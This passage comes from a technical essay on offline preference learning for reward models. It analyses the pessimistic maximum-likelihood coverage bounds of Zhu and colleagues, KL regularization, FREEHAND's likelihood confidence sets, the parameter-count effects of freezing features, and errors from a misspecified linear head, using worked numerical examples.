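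Zhu and colleagues simulated the example for n from 10 to 500, with 100 repeats at each size. The maximum likelihood estimate converged in the Σ_D norm, but its greedy policy did not improve, whereas the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. With the radius above and v = 0, that loss would have stayed at 0.1 throughout, so the simulation must have used a smaller radius or a different reference vector. A radius one tenth as large would work, because the policy would switch to a₄ at about 390 comparisons and the penalty on a₁ would be 2, just above its inflated estimate of 1.46. At one twentieth, the penalty would be 1, and the algorithm would pick a₁ after a misleading label, as the greedy policy does. The range of radii that are both safe and useful is narrow here, and in a real problem the analyst wouldn't know where it lies.

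### Why only one policy needs coverage

Theorem 3.2 is the general guarantee. For any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f · ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{(Σ_D+λI)⁻¹},

where J is the true average reward and π* is the best policy. (The paper absorbs the 2 into C.) The right-hand side is the width of the confidence set at π*, that is, the radius times the coverage coefficient, counted once on each side of the estimate.

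The proof is short. Let J′(π) be the true average reward minus θ*ᵀv, and split the loss into three differences:

[J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

The middle term is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score. The last term is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains θ*, since the worst-case value over the set can't exceed the true value. That leaves the first term, the amount by which the algorithm undervalues the best policy. Both θ* and the worst-case θ lie within f of θ̂, so they are at most 2f apart, and the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

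The same argument fails for a greedy policy because the last bracket becomes the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the policy it chose. Greedy selection favors overestimated policies, so a guarantee has to assume that the data cover every policy the algorithm might choose. Pessimism only requires the data to cover π*. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so π̂ does nearly as well as, or better than, every policy that the comparisons cover well.

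In the four-action example, the coverage coefficient of a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)). The paper omits the square root, but with or without it, the coefficient tends to 1 as n grows and the loss bound falls as 1/√n.

Theorem 3.10 gives a matching lower bound for the family of problems in which the best policy has a coverage coefficient of at most Λ, with v = 0. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², there is a feature map for which every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem in the family. The construction uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. The third response has a feature vector of zero, and annotators compare the other two only with it. For each prompt, a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response, and the rest involve the second. The first response is slightly better than the second for some prompts and slightly worse for others, so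 the method must identify the better one for each prompt. There are about 6n/(dΛ²) relevant labels per prompt, too few to detect a reward difference much smaller than Λ√(d/n).

The bounds in the two theorems depend on d, n and Λ in the same way, but they depend differently on the reward range. Every comparison in the lower-bound construction is close to a tie, so the lower bound has no factor matching the 1/γ in Theorem 3.2. Pessimistic maximum likelihood is optimal up to a constant only if we treat 1/γ as a constant.

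### The choice of reference vector

Pessimism in ordinary offline reinforcement learning has no reference vector, because the data contain rewards and not just differences between them. Zhu and colleagues show why preference learning needs one, using two responses to a single prompt with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1) up to sign, so Σ_D has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. The first feature is the same for both responses, so the comparisons can't determine its weight, but that weight doesn't affect the choice between them.

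If v = 0, the coverage coefficient of the first response is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which grows without limit as λ approaches 0. At λ = 0.0001 it is about 100. The bound of Theorem 3.2 is then useless, even though the data may show which of the two responses is better. If v is instead (1, 0), the features of the second response, the difference between the first response's features and v is (0, 1), and the coefficient is at most 1.

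The paper's rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data. This works badly in the paper's four-action example, where the most common response is a₂, which appears in every comparison. With v = (1, 0, 0), the penalty is zero on a₂, 19.8/√n on a₁, and 19.8 or slightly more on a₃ and a₄. The algorithm picks a₂, losing 1.1, until n reaches about 39,000, and then picks a₁, losing 1.0. These losses are the same whichever way the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ goes, so the algorithm does worse than the greedy policy, which usually chooses correctly.

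Theorem 3.2 still holds here because the coverage coefficient of a₄ measured from a₂ is about √n, which makes the bound vacuous. But the example limits the paper's remark that subtracting a constant vector leaves the chosen policy unchanged. The remark holds for a policy that is greedy with respect to one θ, but a pessimistic policy depends on v, because v determines which response has no penalty.

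If v is the average feature vector of an actual policy, that policy scores exactly zero. π̂ therefore scores at least zero, and with probability 1 − δ it is no worse than the reference policy. The sensible reference is thus a policy already known to be acceptable. This choice is also practical for embeddings, since two responses rarely have identical vectors and "most common" has little meaning. For example, v can be the average embedding of the starting model's responses to the same prompts, in which case any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt cancels.

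### Whether a KL penalty is already pessimistic

Developers usually train a policy to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, and rarely train a greedy one. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy π_ref, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). One might object that a confidence set adds nothing, because the penalty already keeps the policy near familiar responses.

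Zhu and colleagues partly accept this. They say that InstructGPT's training included such a regularization term, which kept the policy within the coverage of the pretrained model, and that their analysis gives a rationale for it. They also list the full procedure, which fine-tunes a policy instead of choosing actions greedily, among the questions their theory leaves open.

The four-action example shows how the two penalties differ. Let π_ref give each response probability 1/4, for an average true reward of −0.45, and let β = 1. After a misleading label, the KL-regularized policy puts about 80% of its probability on a₁ and a₂, and its average true reward drops to −0.74. The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't account for the fact that the comparisons test the direction of a₄ n − 1 times and that of a₁ hardly at all. A larger β would limit the damage, but only by keeping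 the policy close to π_ref, whose average true reward is −0.45.

The strongest support for the objection is a theorem by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so every policy that could be optimal under the KL objective gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under π_ref. Data that cover π_ref therefore cover all of these policies, up to that factor. As a result, plain maximum likelihood, with no confidence set, comes within ε of the KL-regularized optimum after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, which is better than the 1/ε² that Theorem 3.2 implies for the unregularized problem.

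The theorem's bound has a leading factor of (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. The theorem measures coverage by how often each response occurs in the data, not by directions in feature space, so it gives no guarantee in the four-action example, where a₄ never occurs. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with linear rewards, six responses and β = 1, and found that greedy estimates performed about as well as optimistic ones. But those algorithms collected new comparisons as they ran, so the result is only weak evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

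Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude the opposite, that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to the reward model. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of loss. Wu and colleagues compare a policy with the best one under the same KL penalty, whereas Huang and colleagues compare policies by true reward, as Theorem 3.2 does. The penalized optimum is generally close to the best policy in true reward only when β is small, and the exponential factor then dominates.

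Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities. If rewards range up to R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by about exp(R/β), while the optimal policy under their method can multiply it by about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, these factors are roughly 22,000 and 11. The chi-squared divergence also measures how well the accuracy of a reward model trained on samples from π_ref carries over to another policy, so penalizing it is a form of pessimism. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the comparison policy, but it keeps a factor exponential in R, which they consider intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

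For linear rewards on fixed features, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the KL penalty and adds pessimism to the reward estimate. It chooses the reward function that minimizes the usual loss plus α times the highest KL-regularized value any policy could reach under that function, so a reward function that gives some policy a high value must fit the data well to be chosen. The paper shows that the resulting policy maximizes a worst case over a likelihood-based confidence set, without requiring the analyst to construct that set. It fixes the zero point by requiring the average reward under a chosen calibration policy to be zero, much as v does in the 2023 algorithm.

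The method's loss bound shrinks as 1/√n and contains the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy, measured in the norm defined by the inverse of Σ_D + λI. Unlike the bound in Theorem 3.2, it also contains the squared distance, in the same norm, between the average features of the learned policy and those of the calibration policy. In the four-action example, that squared distance can grow in proportion to n, which makes the bound vacuous. In a simulation with 50 responses, ten-dimensional features from a fixed network and β = 1, the method's loss, averaged over 50 runs, was consistently lower than that of plain maximum likelihood. So explicit pessimism can still help when the objective has a KL term.

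Results from 2026 make the trade-off more precise, mostly for problems where the learner observes rewards directly. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), estimators without pessimism reach the 1/ε rate either when the data cover every policy or with an added factor exponential in 1/β. With pessimism, the data need only cover the optimal policy, and the dependence on 1/β is polynomial. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the optimal policy as necessary too. Two-player games are a partial exception, since *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains sharp guarantees from least squares alone, under a coverage condition adapted to games.

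The exponential factor reflects a real failure of plain estimates, not just a weakness of the proofs. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) constructs problems in which the data come from π_ref itself and cover the optimum to within a constant factor, yet the policy computed from plain estimates loses a constant fraction of the largest possible total reward. The failure requires the number of rarely seen responses to be nearly proportional to the sample size n, and β to be below roughly the reward range divided by log n, which for 40,000 samples is about a tenth of the range, up to a constant. At such a β, the factor exp(r/β) can outweigh a starting probability of 1/n, so a response whose reward is overestimated by chance can receive most of the policy's probability. A pessimistic version of the same estimator avoids this loss.

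Liu's construction estimates every response separately. A linear head shares d weights among all responses, so the danger is a direction in feature space that few comparisons test, rather than an uncompared response in itself. The first coordinate of the four-action example is such a direction. A KL penalty doesn't measure distance in these directions.

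## What freezing removes from a general likelihood confidence set

The pessimistic algorithm can use an ellipsoid as its confidence set only because the reward is linear in θ. If developers train the language model along with the head, there is no fixed φ from which to compute Σ_D, and the analyst needs another kind of confidence set. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, construct one that works for any class of reward functions. The size of the class affects their loss bound mainly through one number. Comparing that number for a linear head and a fully trained network gives a first estimate of how much freezing reduces the bound.

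### A confidence set for any class of rewards

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, starts from a class of reward functions, such as all linear heads on a given embedding or all settings of a neural network's weights. It finds the function r̂ that makes the observed preferences most probable, then keeps every function whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of that maximum. It scores each policy by its average reward minus that of a reference policy, using the remaining function that makes this difference smallest, and returns the policy with the highest score. Subtracting the reference policy's reward serves the same purpose as v in the linear algorithm. They suggest using as the reference the policy that generated one side of the comparisons.

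The slack has to be large enough to keep the true reward r* in the set. Because r̂ fits the noise in the labels as well as the signal, its likelihood is at least that of r*, and a larger class allows a closer fit to the noise. The paper measures the size of the class by its bracketing number. A bracket consists of a lower and an upper function, each of which assigns a number to both possible choices in every comparison. It contains a reward function if the choice probabilities under that function always lie between the two. Its width is at most ε if, for every pair of responses, the gaps between the upper and lower functions on the two choices add up to at most ε. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of brackets of width at most ε that together contain the whole class.

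To see why the slack depends on N, take the upper function g of one bracket of width 1/n. For each comparison, divide g's value at the annotator's choice by the true probability of that choice. The expected value of this ratio is the sum of g's two values, which is at most 1 + 1/n because probabilities sum to 1. The product of all n ratios therefore has an expected value of at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds eN/δ with probability at most δ/N, so the chance that this happens for any of the N brackets is at most δ. Otherwise, no function in the class has a likelihood more than eN/δ times that of r*, and r* stays in the set if

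ζ = log N(1/n) + log(e/δ).

The paper writes this as ζ = c · log(N(1/n)/δ), where c is a universal constant.

Theorem 1 assumes realizability (r* belongs to the class), rewards between 0 and r_max, and independently drawn pairs. For any target policy π, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (C(π)/γ) · √(c · log(N(1/n)/δ)/n),

where c is another constant and γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over gaps up to r_max. The coverage coefficient C(π) compares two errors for each reward function in the class: its average error in the reward gap between π and the reference policy, and its root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of pairs drawn like those in the data. C(π) is the largest ratio of the first to the second. As in the linear case, only the target policy needs coverage.

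### The bracketing number of a linear head

By Proposition 1, log N(ε) is at most of order d · log(BL/ε) for rewards θᵀφ with features of length at most L and weights of length at most B. The proof works because φ is the same for every member of the class, so two nearby weight vectors give nearly equal rewards to every response.

If two weight vectors are a distance η apart, their rewards differ by at most Lη and their reward gaps by at most 2Lη. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so their choice probabilities differ by at most Lη/2. Setting η = ε/(2L) keeps this difference within ε/4, and moving the probabilities up and down by ε/4 then gives a bracket of width ε. It remains to choose enough points that every weight vector in the ball of radius B lies within η of one of them. In d dimensions, (1 + 2B/η)ᵈ points are enough, so

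log N(ε) ≤ d · log(1 + 4BL/ε).

With frozen features, the log-bracketing number is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the size of the pretrained network. Feng and Fu (2025) cite the same order for linear classes in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*. Their regret bound for a learner that collects comparisons as it learns also contains the log-bracketing number.

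In the running example, d = 2,048, n = 40,000 and reward gaps lie within ±4, so BL = 2. The formula gives log N(1/n) ≈ 26,000, a slack so large that the confidence set is useless. The zero reward function, which gives every choice a probability of 1/2, has a total loss of 40,000 × 0.693, or about 27,700. The set excludes it only if the best head's total loss is below about 1,800, which means giving the annotators' actual choices a typical probability of 96%. Any head is unlikely to reach that if annotators disagree as often as InstructGPT's contractors did. While the zero function is in the set, no policy can score above zero. The reference policy scores exactly zero, so FREEHAND cannot find a policy that scores higher.

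Much of this slack comes from the proof. In classical large-sample theory, twice the log-likelihood gap between θ̂ and θ* has approximately a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% slack of about 1,080. With that slack, the confidence set would exclude the zero function once the best head's log-likelihood exceeded that of coin flips by 0.027 per pair. An analyst could reasonably use the smaller slack, but Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

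### Recovering the ellipsoid bound

With a linear head, a weight vector θ misjudges the gap between π and the reference policy by (φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ(θ* − θ), where v is the reference policy's average feature vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{Σ_D⁻¹} · ‖θ* − θ‖_{Σ_D}.

The second factor is the root-mean-square error in reward gaps over the dataset. Zhan and colleagues note that their proofs still hold with this empirical error in the denominator of C(π). With that change, C(π) is at most the coverage coefficient of the linear theory, and Theorem 1 becomes the bound of Zhu and colleagues with d · log(1 + 4BLn) in place of d. In the example, the logarithm is about 12.7, which makes the bound 3.6 times as large. The logarithm comes from adding up failure probabilities over all the brackets, which the linear proof avoids by measuring the noise only at θ*.

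When rewards run from −BL to BL, the factors exp(2r_max) and exp(4BL) in the number of comparisons are equal, because shifting the rewards to start at zero makes r_max equal to 2BL. The milder dependence on the reward range in the paper's comparison, which has exp(2r_max) in place of exp(4BL), is therefore not a real improvement in this case.

Convexity does give a real improvement for the linear head. The loss at θ exceeds its minimum by at least (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²_{Σ_D}, so every θ in the likelihood set satisfies

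‖θ − θ̂‖_{Σ_D} ≤ √(2ζ/(γn)).

This radius contains 1/√γ where Lemma 3.1 has 1/γ. In the example, the radius is 8.6, compared with 13 from the lemma, even though ζ includes the extra logarithm. With the classical slack, it would be about 1.7.

Frozen features also make the worst case computable. For a given policy, the analyst minimizes a linear function of θ over a convex set, a standard problem in d variables. Zhan and colleagues call the planning step computationally hard in general, so as a practical substitute they replace the limit on the log-likelihood with a penalty and alternate gradient steps on the policy and the reward. If this search misses the worst reward function, the policy's score is too high and the guarantee fails. Failing to find the exact maximum of the likelihood does less harm, because measuring the slack from a lower value only enlarges the set.

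### The cost of training more weights

The covering argument extends to a network with P trained weights if a small change in the weights cannot change any reward by much. The logarithm of the bracketing number is then about P times a logarithm that depends on the allowed weight range, the sensitivity of the output to the weights, and 1/ε. *Diffusion Transformers are Provably Optimal In-context Generators* (2026) uses this kind of bound for a class of transformers, and notes that covering a larger trainable network would require that network's full parameter count, weight range and sensitivity.

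The table applies the count to a two-billion-parameter model with 2,048-dimensional embeddings and 40,000 comparisons. Every row uses the linear head's logarithm of 12.7.

| What training changes | Trained weights | √(log N/n) | Relative to linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 2,048 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Network with 64 hidden units on frozen embeddings | 131,000 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Rank-8 adapters on 100 square matrices of width 2,048 | 3.3 million | 32 | 40 |
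| Whole model | 2 billion | 800 | 990 |

Freezing thus reduces the square-root term about a thousandfold. The reduction is larger if the logarithm includes depth. In a lemma that Sun and colleagues adapt for fully connected networks, the logarithm contains the depth times the log of the number of weights. For 20 layers and two billion weights, this logarithm is at least 490, which makes the reduction more than 6,000-fold.

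However, both bounds are vacuous at this sample size. With all constants and C(π) set to 1, multiplying by 1/γ ≈ 57 gives a bound of 46 for the head and 45,000 for the whole model, but the loss cannot exceed 4. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about 140 million comparisons for the head and 225 trillion for the whole model. The smaller class is also more likely to exclude the true reward, and log N does not account for this.

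A small network on frozen embeddings relaxes the linearity assumption. Sun and colleagues prove a convergence rate for this case, assuming that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding and that training gets close to the global minimum of the loss. They measure error by the average log ratio of true to predicted choice probabilities, with a cap so that one confident mistake cannot make it infinite. Up to constants and logarithms, their bound shrinks as

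n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β + d)).

Here β measures the smoothness of the reward, roughly how many bounded derivatives it has, and α runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when near-certain preferences are rarer. With α = β = 1 and d = 2,048, the exponent is about −0.001, so halving this term takes more than 10³⁰⁸ times as many comparisons. A rate of n^(−1/2) would require β of about 1,000. The theorem therefore shows that the method eventually converges, but it doesn't explain success with realistic amounts of data. The rate is slow because smooth functions of 2,048 variables form a very large class, and the theorem lets the number of nonzero weights grow almost in proportion to n. The fixed network in the table has a much better rate, provided it can represent the true reward.

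Low-rank adapters are another intermediate case. They leave each pretrained weight matrix unchanged and add a trained matrix of rank r, the product of two thin matrices. For a single d × d matrix, *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proves that the excess risk is at most of order rd · log n/n and, for the hardest problems, at least of order rd/n. In that setting, the worst-case excess risk is therefore proportional to the number of adapter weights divided by n, up to a log factor. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) bounds the generalization error in terms of the number of bits in the trained weights. For square weight matrices, training only one of the two thin matrices halves that number. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) finds a generalization gap of order √(r/n), up to logarithms,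 for adapters with random factors. But even a small adapter changes φ during training, so Lemma 3.1 does not apply.

### The curvature term for nonlinear rewards

Let G and H be upper limits on the sizes of the reward's first and second derivatives with respect to the trained weights. Theorem A.2 of Zhu and colleagues, the nonlinear version of Lemma 3.1, bounds the error in the weights by

C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + H/γ + GHB)B²),

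where d now counts all the trained weights and Σ_D uses differences between the reward's gradients at θ*. For a linear head, H is zero and the formula reduces to Lemma 3.1. Otherwise, the terms containing H put a floor under the bound. With G = 1, B = 2 and 1/γ ≈ 57, the floor is about 15√H, which is 1.5 even when H is only 0.01.

These terms come from the second derivative of the loss, which now includes, for each pair, the second derivative of the reward gap multiplied by the difference between the label and its predicted probability. This product can be negative, and the proof uses its worst-case value for every pair. At θ* the differences have mean zero, so the products largely cancel and the resulting bound is loose there. Far from θ* the products may not cancel, and the loss can have other local minima.

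Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues has no such floor, because its proof does not expand the loss in the weights. The theorem bounds the mean squared error in reward gaps by a constant times log(N(1/n)/δ)/(γ²n), which vanishes for any class whose log N(1/n) grows more slowly than n. FREEHAND therefore has a vanishing error bound for nonlinear rewards in such classes, but not for their weights. Error in a neural network's weights is a poor target anyway, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

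### How much of the gain comes from the bound

A parameter count reflects the whole class of functions a network could represent, but fine-tuning may explore only a small part of that class. If fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the reward is nearly linear in the change, the fully fine-tuned network behaves like a linear head whose features are the reward's derivatives with respect to all two billion weights.

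The proof of Lemma 3.1 uses d only as an upper bound on the sum of μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) over the eigenvalues μᵢ of Σ_D. At most n of these eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum also cannot exceed n, which is 40,000 here. Raising the bound from 2,048 to 40,000 increases the square-root term by a factor of 4.4, whereas raising it to two billion would increase the term by a factor of 990. The difference can be smaller if the eigenvalues decay. With μᵢ = 1/i² and λ = 0.0001, the sum is 152 for 2,048 features and 157 for two billion. Real embeddings and gradients would have different eigenvalues, but the example shows that extra parameters can increase the sum very little.

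Bounds based on the norms of the weight matrices lead to the same conclusion. *On Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers* (2024) gives a covering bound that is the smaller of two terms, one that grows with log(1/ε) and one of the form q²/ε², where q depends on the norm constraints. At the resolution ε = 1/n used in Theorem 1, the second term is q²n², or 1.6 billion times q², which is too large to be useful. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) also derives norm-based covering bounds.

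A coarser resolution works better. With brackets of width ε, the earlier proof gives a slack of about log N(ε) + nε. If log N(ε) is q²/ε², the best choice of ε makes this about 1.9(qn)^(2/3). For q = 1 that is 2,200, less than a tenth of the 26,000 from counting the linear head's weights, and the two are equal at q ≈ 40. Norm-based covers usually approximate functions only on the observed inputs, but that is enough to set the slack if the analyst treats the pairs as fixed. However, q can grow with the product of the norms of many layers, which may be far above 40, and a linear head can have a norm-based bound too. The thousandfold figure is therefore a ratio of two parameter counts, and the two methods could differ much less in how many comparisons they need.

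Freezing can also improve coverage. If the class contains every possible reward function, C(π) can be as large as the square root of the highest ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability in the data. For text, this ratio compounds with each token, so if π makes every token of a 100-token response 1.1 times as likely as in the data, the ratio is about 13,800 and its square root is about 117. Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly the same dependence on this ratio, using a problem in which the data rarely include the one response whose reward is uncertain.

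A linear head can avoid this problem because its features connect different responses. In the four-action example, the comparisons never include a₄, so the ratio is infinite, yet the linear coverage coefficient is close to 1. A fully trained network also generalizes between responses, but C(π) takes the worst case over every function the network can represent, including ones that training is unlikely to find.

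The d-dimensional count also depends on φ being independent of the labels in the dataset, but a mild violation increases it only slightly. If a developer tries K frozen models on the same comparisons and keeps the best, the class is the union of K linear classes, and log N rises by at most log K. For 100 models, log K is 4.6, compared with a log N of 26,000. If the developer instead trains φ on those comparisons by gradient descent, the union includes every embedding the network can produce, so the full network's count applies, even if the developer then freezes the model and refits the head. The same problem arises when an analyst downloads a model already tuned on the public preference dataset they want to use.

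## What a linear head on fixed features cannot express

All the bounds so far assume realizability, meaning that some weight vector gives every response its true reward. An embedding may not satisfy this. In a case with two features and one kind of comparison, we can work out by hand what maximum likelihood and pessimism do when the assumption fails.

### A preference that depends on the prompt

Let the first feature be 1 if the response is long and 0 if it is short, and let the second be 1 if the prompt asks for detail and 0 otherwise. People want long answers to the 20% of prompts that ask for detail and short answers to the rest. For each prompt, an annotator compares a short answer with a long one and has a 90% chance of picking the length people want. Under Bradley–Terry, the answer of that length therefore has a reward log 9 ≈ 2.20 higher than the other.

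| | Prompt does not ask for detail | Prompt asks for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Features of the short answer | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Features of the long answer | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Feature difference, long minus short | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Annotators choose the long answer | 10% | 90% |
| True reward gap, long minus short | −2.20 | 2.20 |
| Fitted gap | −1.05 | −1.05 |
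| Fitted gap with a product feature | −2.20 | 2.20 |

The second feature depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the two answers' features are subtracted, and the feature difference is the same for both kinds of comparison. Annotators choose the long answer in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of all comparisons, so the fitted weight on length converges to log(0.26/0.74) ≈ −1.05. The head therefore scores the short answer higher on every prompt. A greedy policy chooses the worse answer on 20% of prompts, no matter how much data is collected, and loses 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.44 in average reward.

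Summary statistics would not reveal the problem. The head correctly predicts that annotators choose the long answer 26% of the time. Its accuracy on new pairs is 74%, although 90% is possible. A developer who knew that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time might well attribute the errors to noisy labels.

Adding a third feature, the product of the first two, solves the problem. The feature difference is then (1, 0, 0) for ordinary prompts and (1, 0, 1) for prompts that ask for detail. The weight on length tends to −2.20 and the weight on the product to 4.39, which gives the correct gap for both kinds of prompt. This takes little data. Among 100 comparisons, about 20 involve prompts that ask for detail, and the chance that annotators favor the long answer in half or fewer of 20 such comparisons is below 1 in 100,000.

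In general, a linear head gives equal rewards to responses with equal features and equal reward gaps to pairs with equal feature differences. The second property made it possible to evaluate a₄ in the four-action example, but it causes errors here because the effect of length depends on the prompt. When the norm of θ is bounded, responses with nearly equal features also get nearly equal rewards. For example, if θ has norm at most 2 and a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have embeddings 0.05 apart, their rewards can differ by at most 0.1, so the head can't predict that more than 52.5% of annotators will prefer the correct answer.

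### Why pessimism does not help

With 40,000 comparisons, the fitted weight has a standard error of 0.011, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.07 to −1.02. This interval contains neither of the true gaps, −2.20 and 2.20. More data would narrow it around −1.05.

Lemma 3.1 doesn't apply, because its proof requires the difference between each label and its predicted probability to have mean zero. At the fitted weight, that difference averages zero only over the whole dataset. It averages −0.16 on ordinary prompts and 0.64 on prompts that ask for detail.

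The pessimistic guarantee fails too. If the reference policy always answers briefly and the ideal policy gives long answers to 20% of prompts, the ideal policy's coverage coefficient is only 0.2, which would normally be very favorable. If we allow reward gaps of up to 3, set the unknown constant to 1 and use δ = 0.05, Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss at 40,000 comparisons by about 0.10, but the actual loss is 0.44.

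A larger confidence set would not solve this, because pessimism guards against uncertainty about which reward function in the class is correct, and here none of them is. The ideal policy has average features (0.2, 0.2). So does a policy that gives long answers to a quarter of the ordinary prompts and short answers to all the prompts that ask for detail. Compared with always answering briefly, the ideal policy gains 0.44 in true reward and the other policy loses 0.44. Every weight vector gives the two policies the same value, so no confidence set of weight vectors can separate them, including the likelihood set of Zhan and colleagues when the class consists of linear heads on these features.

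### What maximum likelihood converges to

Maximum likelihood still has a well-defined limit when the model is wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the expected Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus a weighted average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. For one pair, the divergence between the true preference probability p and the model's probability q is

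KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and each pair's weight is the frequency with which it appears in the data. The fitted reward is therefore the member of the class closest to the annotators' preferences on the pairs they compared. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) describes the same kind of limit for maximum likelihood on ordinary samples. In the length example, the divergence is 0.08 for ordinary prompts and 0.92 for prompts that ask for detail, so the average is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.25. No other weight on length has a lower average.

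The frequency of each pair affects the limit unless the class contains the true preferences, in which case the divergence can reach zero on every pair. Suppose a developer collects extra comparisons on prompts that ask for detail, until they make up 60% of the dataset. Annotators now choose the long answer 58% of the time, and the weight becomes 0.32. The resulting policy always gives long answers and is wrong on 80% of the prompts people send, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed. With the product feature, the mix of prompts affects only the precision of the estimates, provided that both kinds of prompt appear.

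The choice of response pairs can have the same effect, even for a single prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on the comparisons, using β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood instead of a separate reward model. The example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter. For small policy changes, the policy's implied reward is linear in a single feature with values 1, −1 and 0, so the same arithmetic applies to a linear head.

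If annotators compare only the first and third responses, the true reward gap is 1 and the fitted weight is also 1. The fitted rewards are then 1, −1 and 0, which puts the best response last. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the weight is about −0.43 and the best response comes first. It drops from first to last once annotators compare the first and third responses about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. The starting policy in Gopalan and colleagues' example covers all the responses well, giving each probability 1/3. They conclude that good coverage does not guarantee a good policy when the class is wrong.

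Both examples assume that annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If they don't, the fitted scores can depend on how often each pair was compared, even when the model has a separate score for every response. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when annotators are nearly indifferent, such a fit amounts to weighted least squares on the log-odds of their choices. It discards any cycles in those log-odds, and in the paper's three-item example it ranks B above A although A is better on reflection. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead defines scores by an equally weighted projection of the log-odds for all pairs, so the target does not depend on the comparison frequencies. This requires an estimate for every pair, which is realistic for a leaderboard of language models but not for responses that appear in one comparison each.

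Misspecification also changes the standard errors. Let θ° be the limit of the fitted weights, A the Hessian of the expected loss at θ°, and B the covariance matrix of one comparison's gradient, (s − σ(θ°ᵀz))z. When the model is correct, A = B and the covariance of the estimate is about A⁻¹/n. In general, for independent comparisons, it is about

A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n,

which statisticians call the sandwich form. It estimates the variation in the gradients from the data instead of assuming that the model predicts it.

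In the length example with one label per prompt, A and B are both 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.192 in the length coordinate, so the correction makes no difference. It matters when annotators label the same prompt repeatedly, because the head's prediction is then wrong in the same direction for all of that prompt's labels. This correlates their gradients, so B must be computed from gradients summed within each prompt. With ten labels for each of 4,000 prompts, this raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.027. The corrected interval measures how precisely the data determine the fitted gap of −1.05, but that gap is still wrong for every prompt.

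### How approximation error affects decisions

The length example has a large approximation error, since no linear reward comes within 1.10 of the truth on every response, even after adding a constant for each prompt. When features fit the reward to within a small ε, the loss in quality of the chosen response can be expected to stay within a few multiples of ε only if the data cover the relevant responses.

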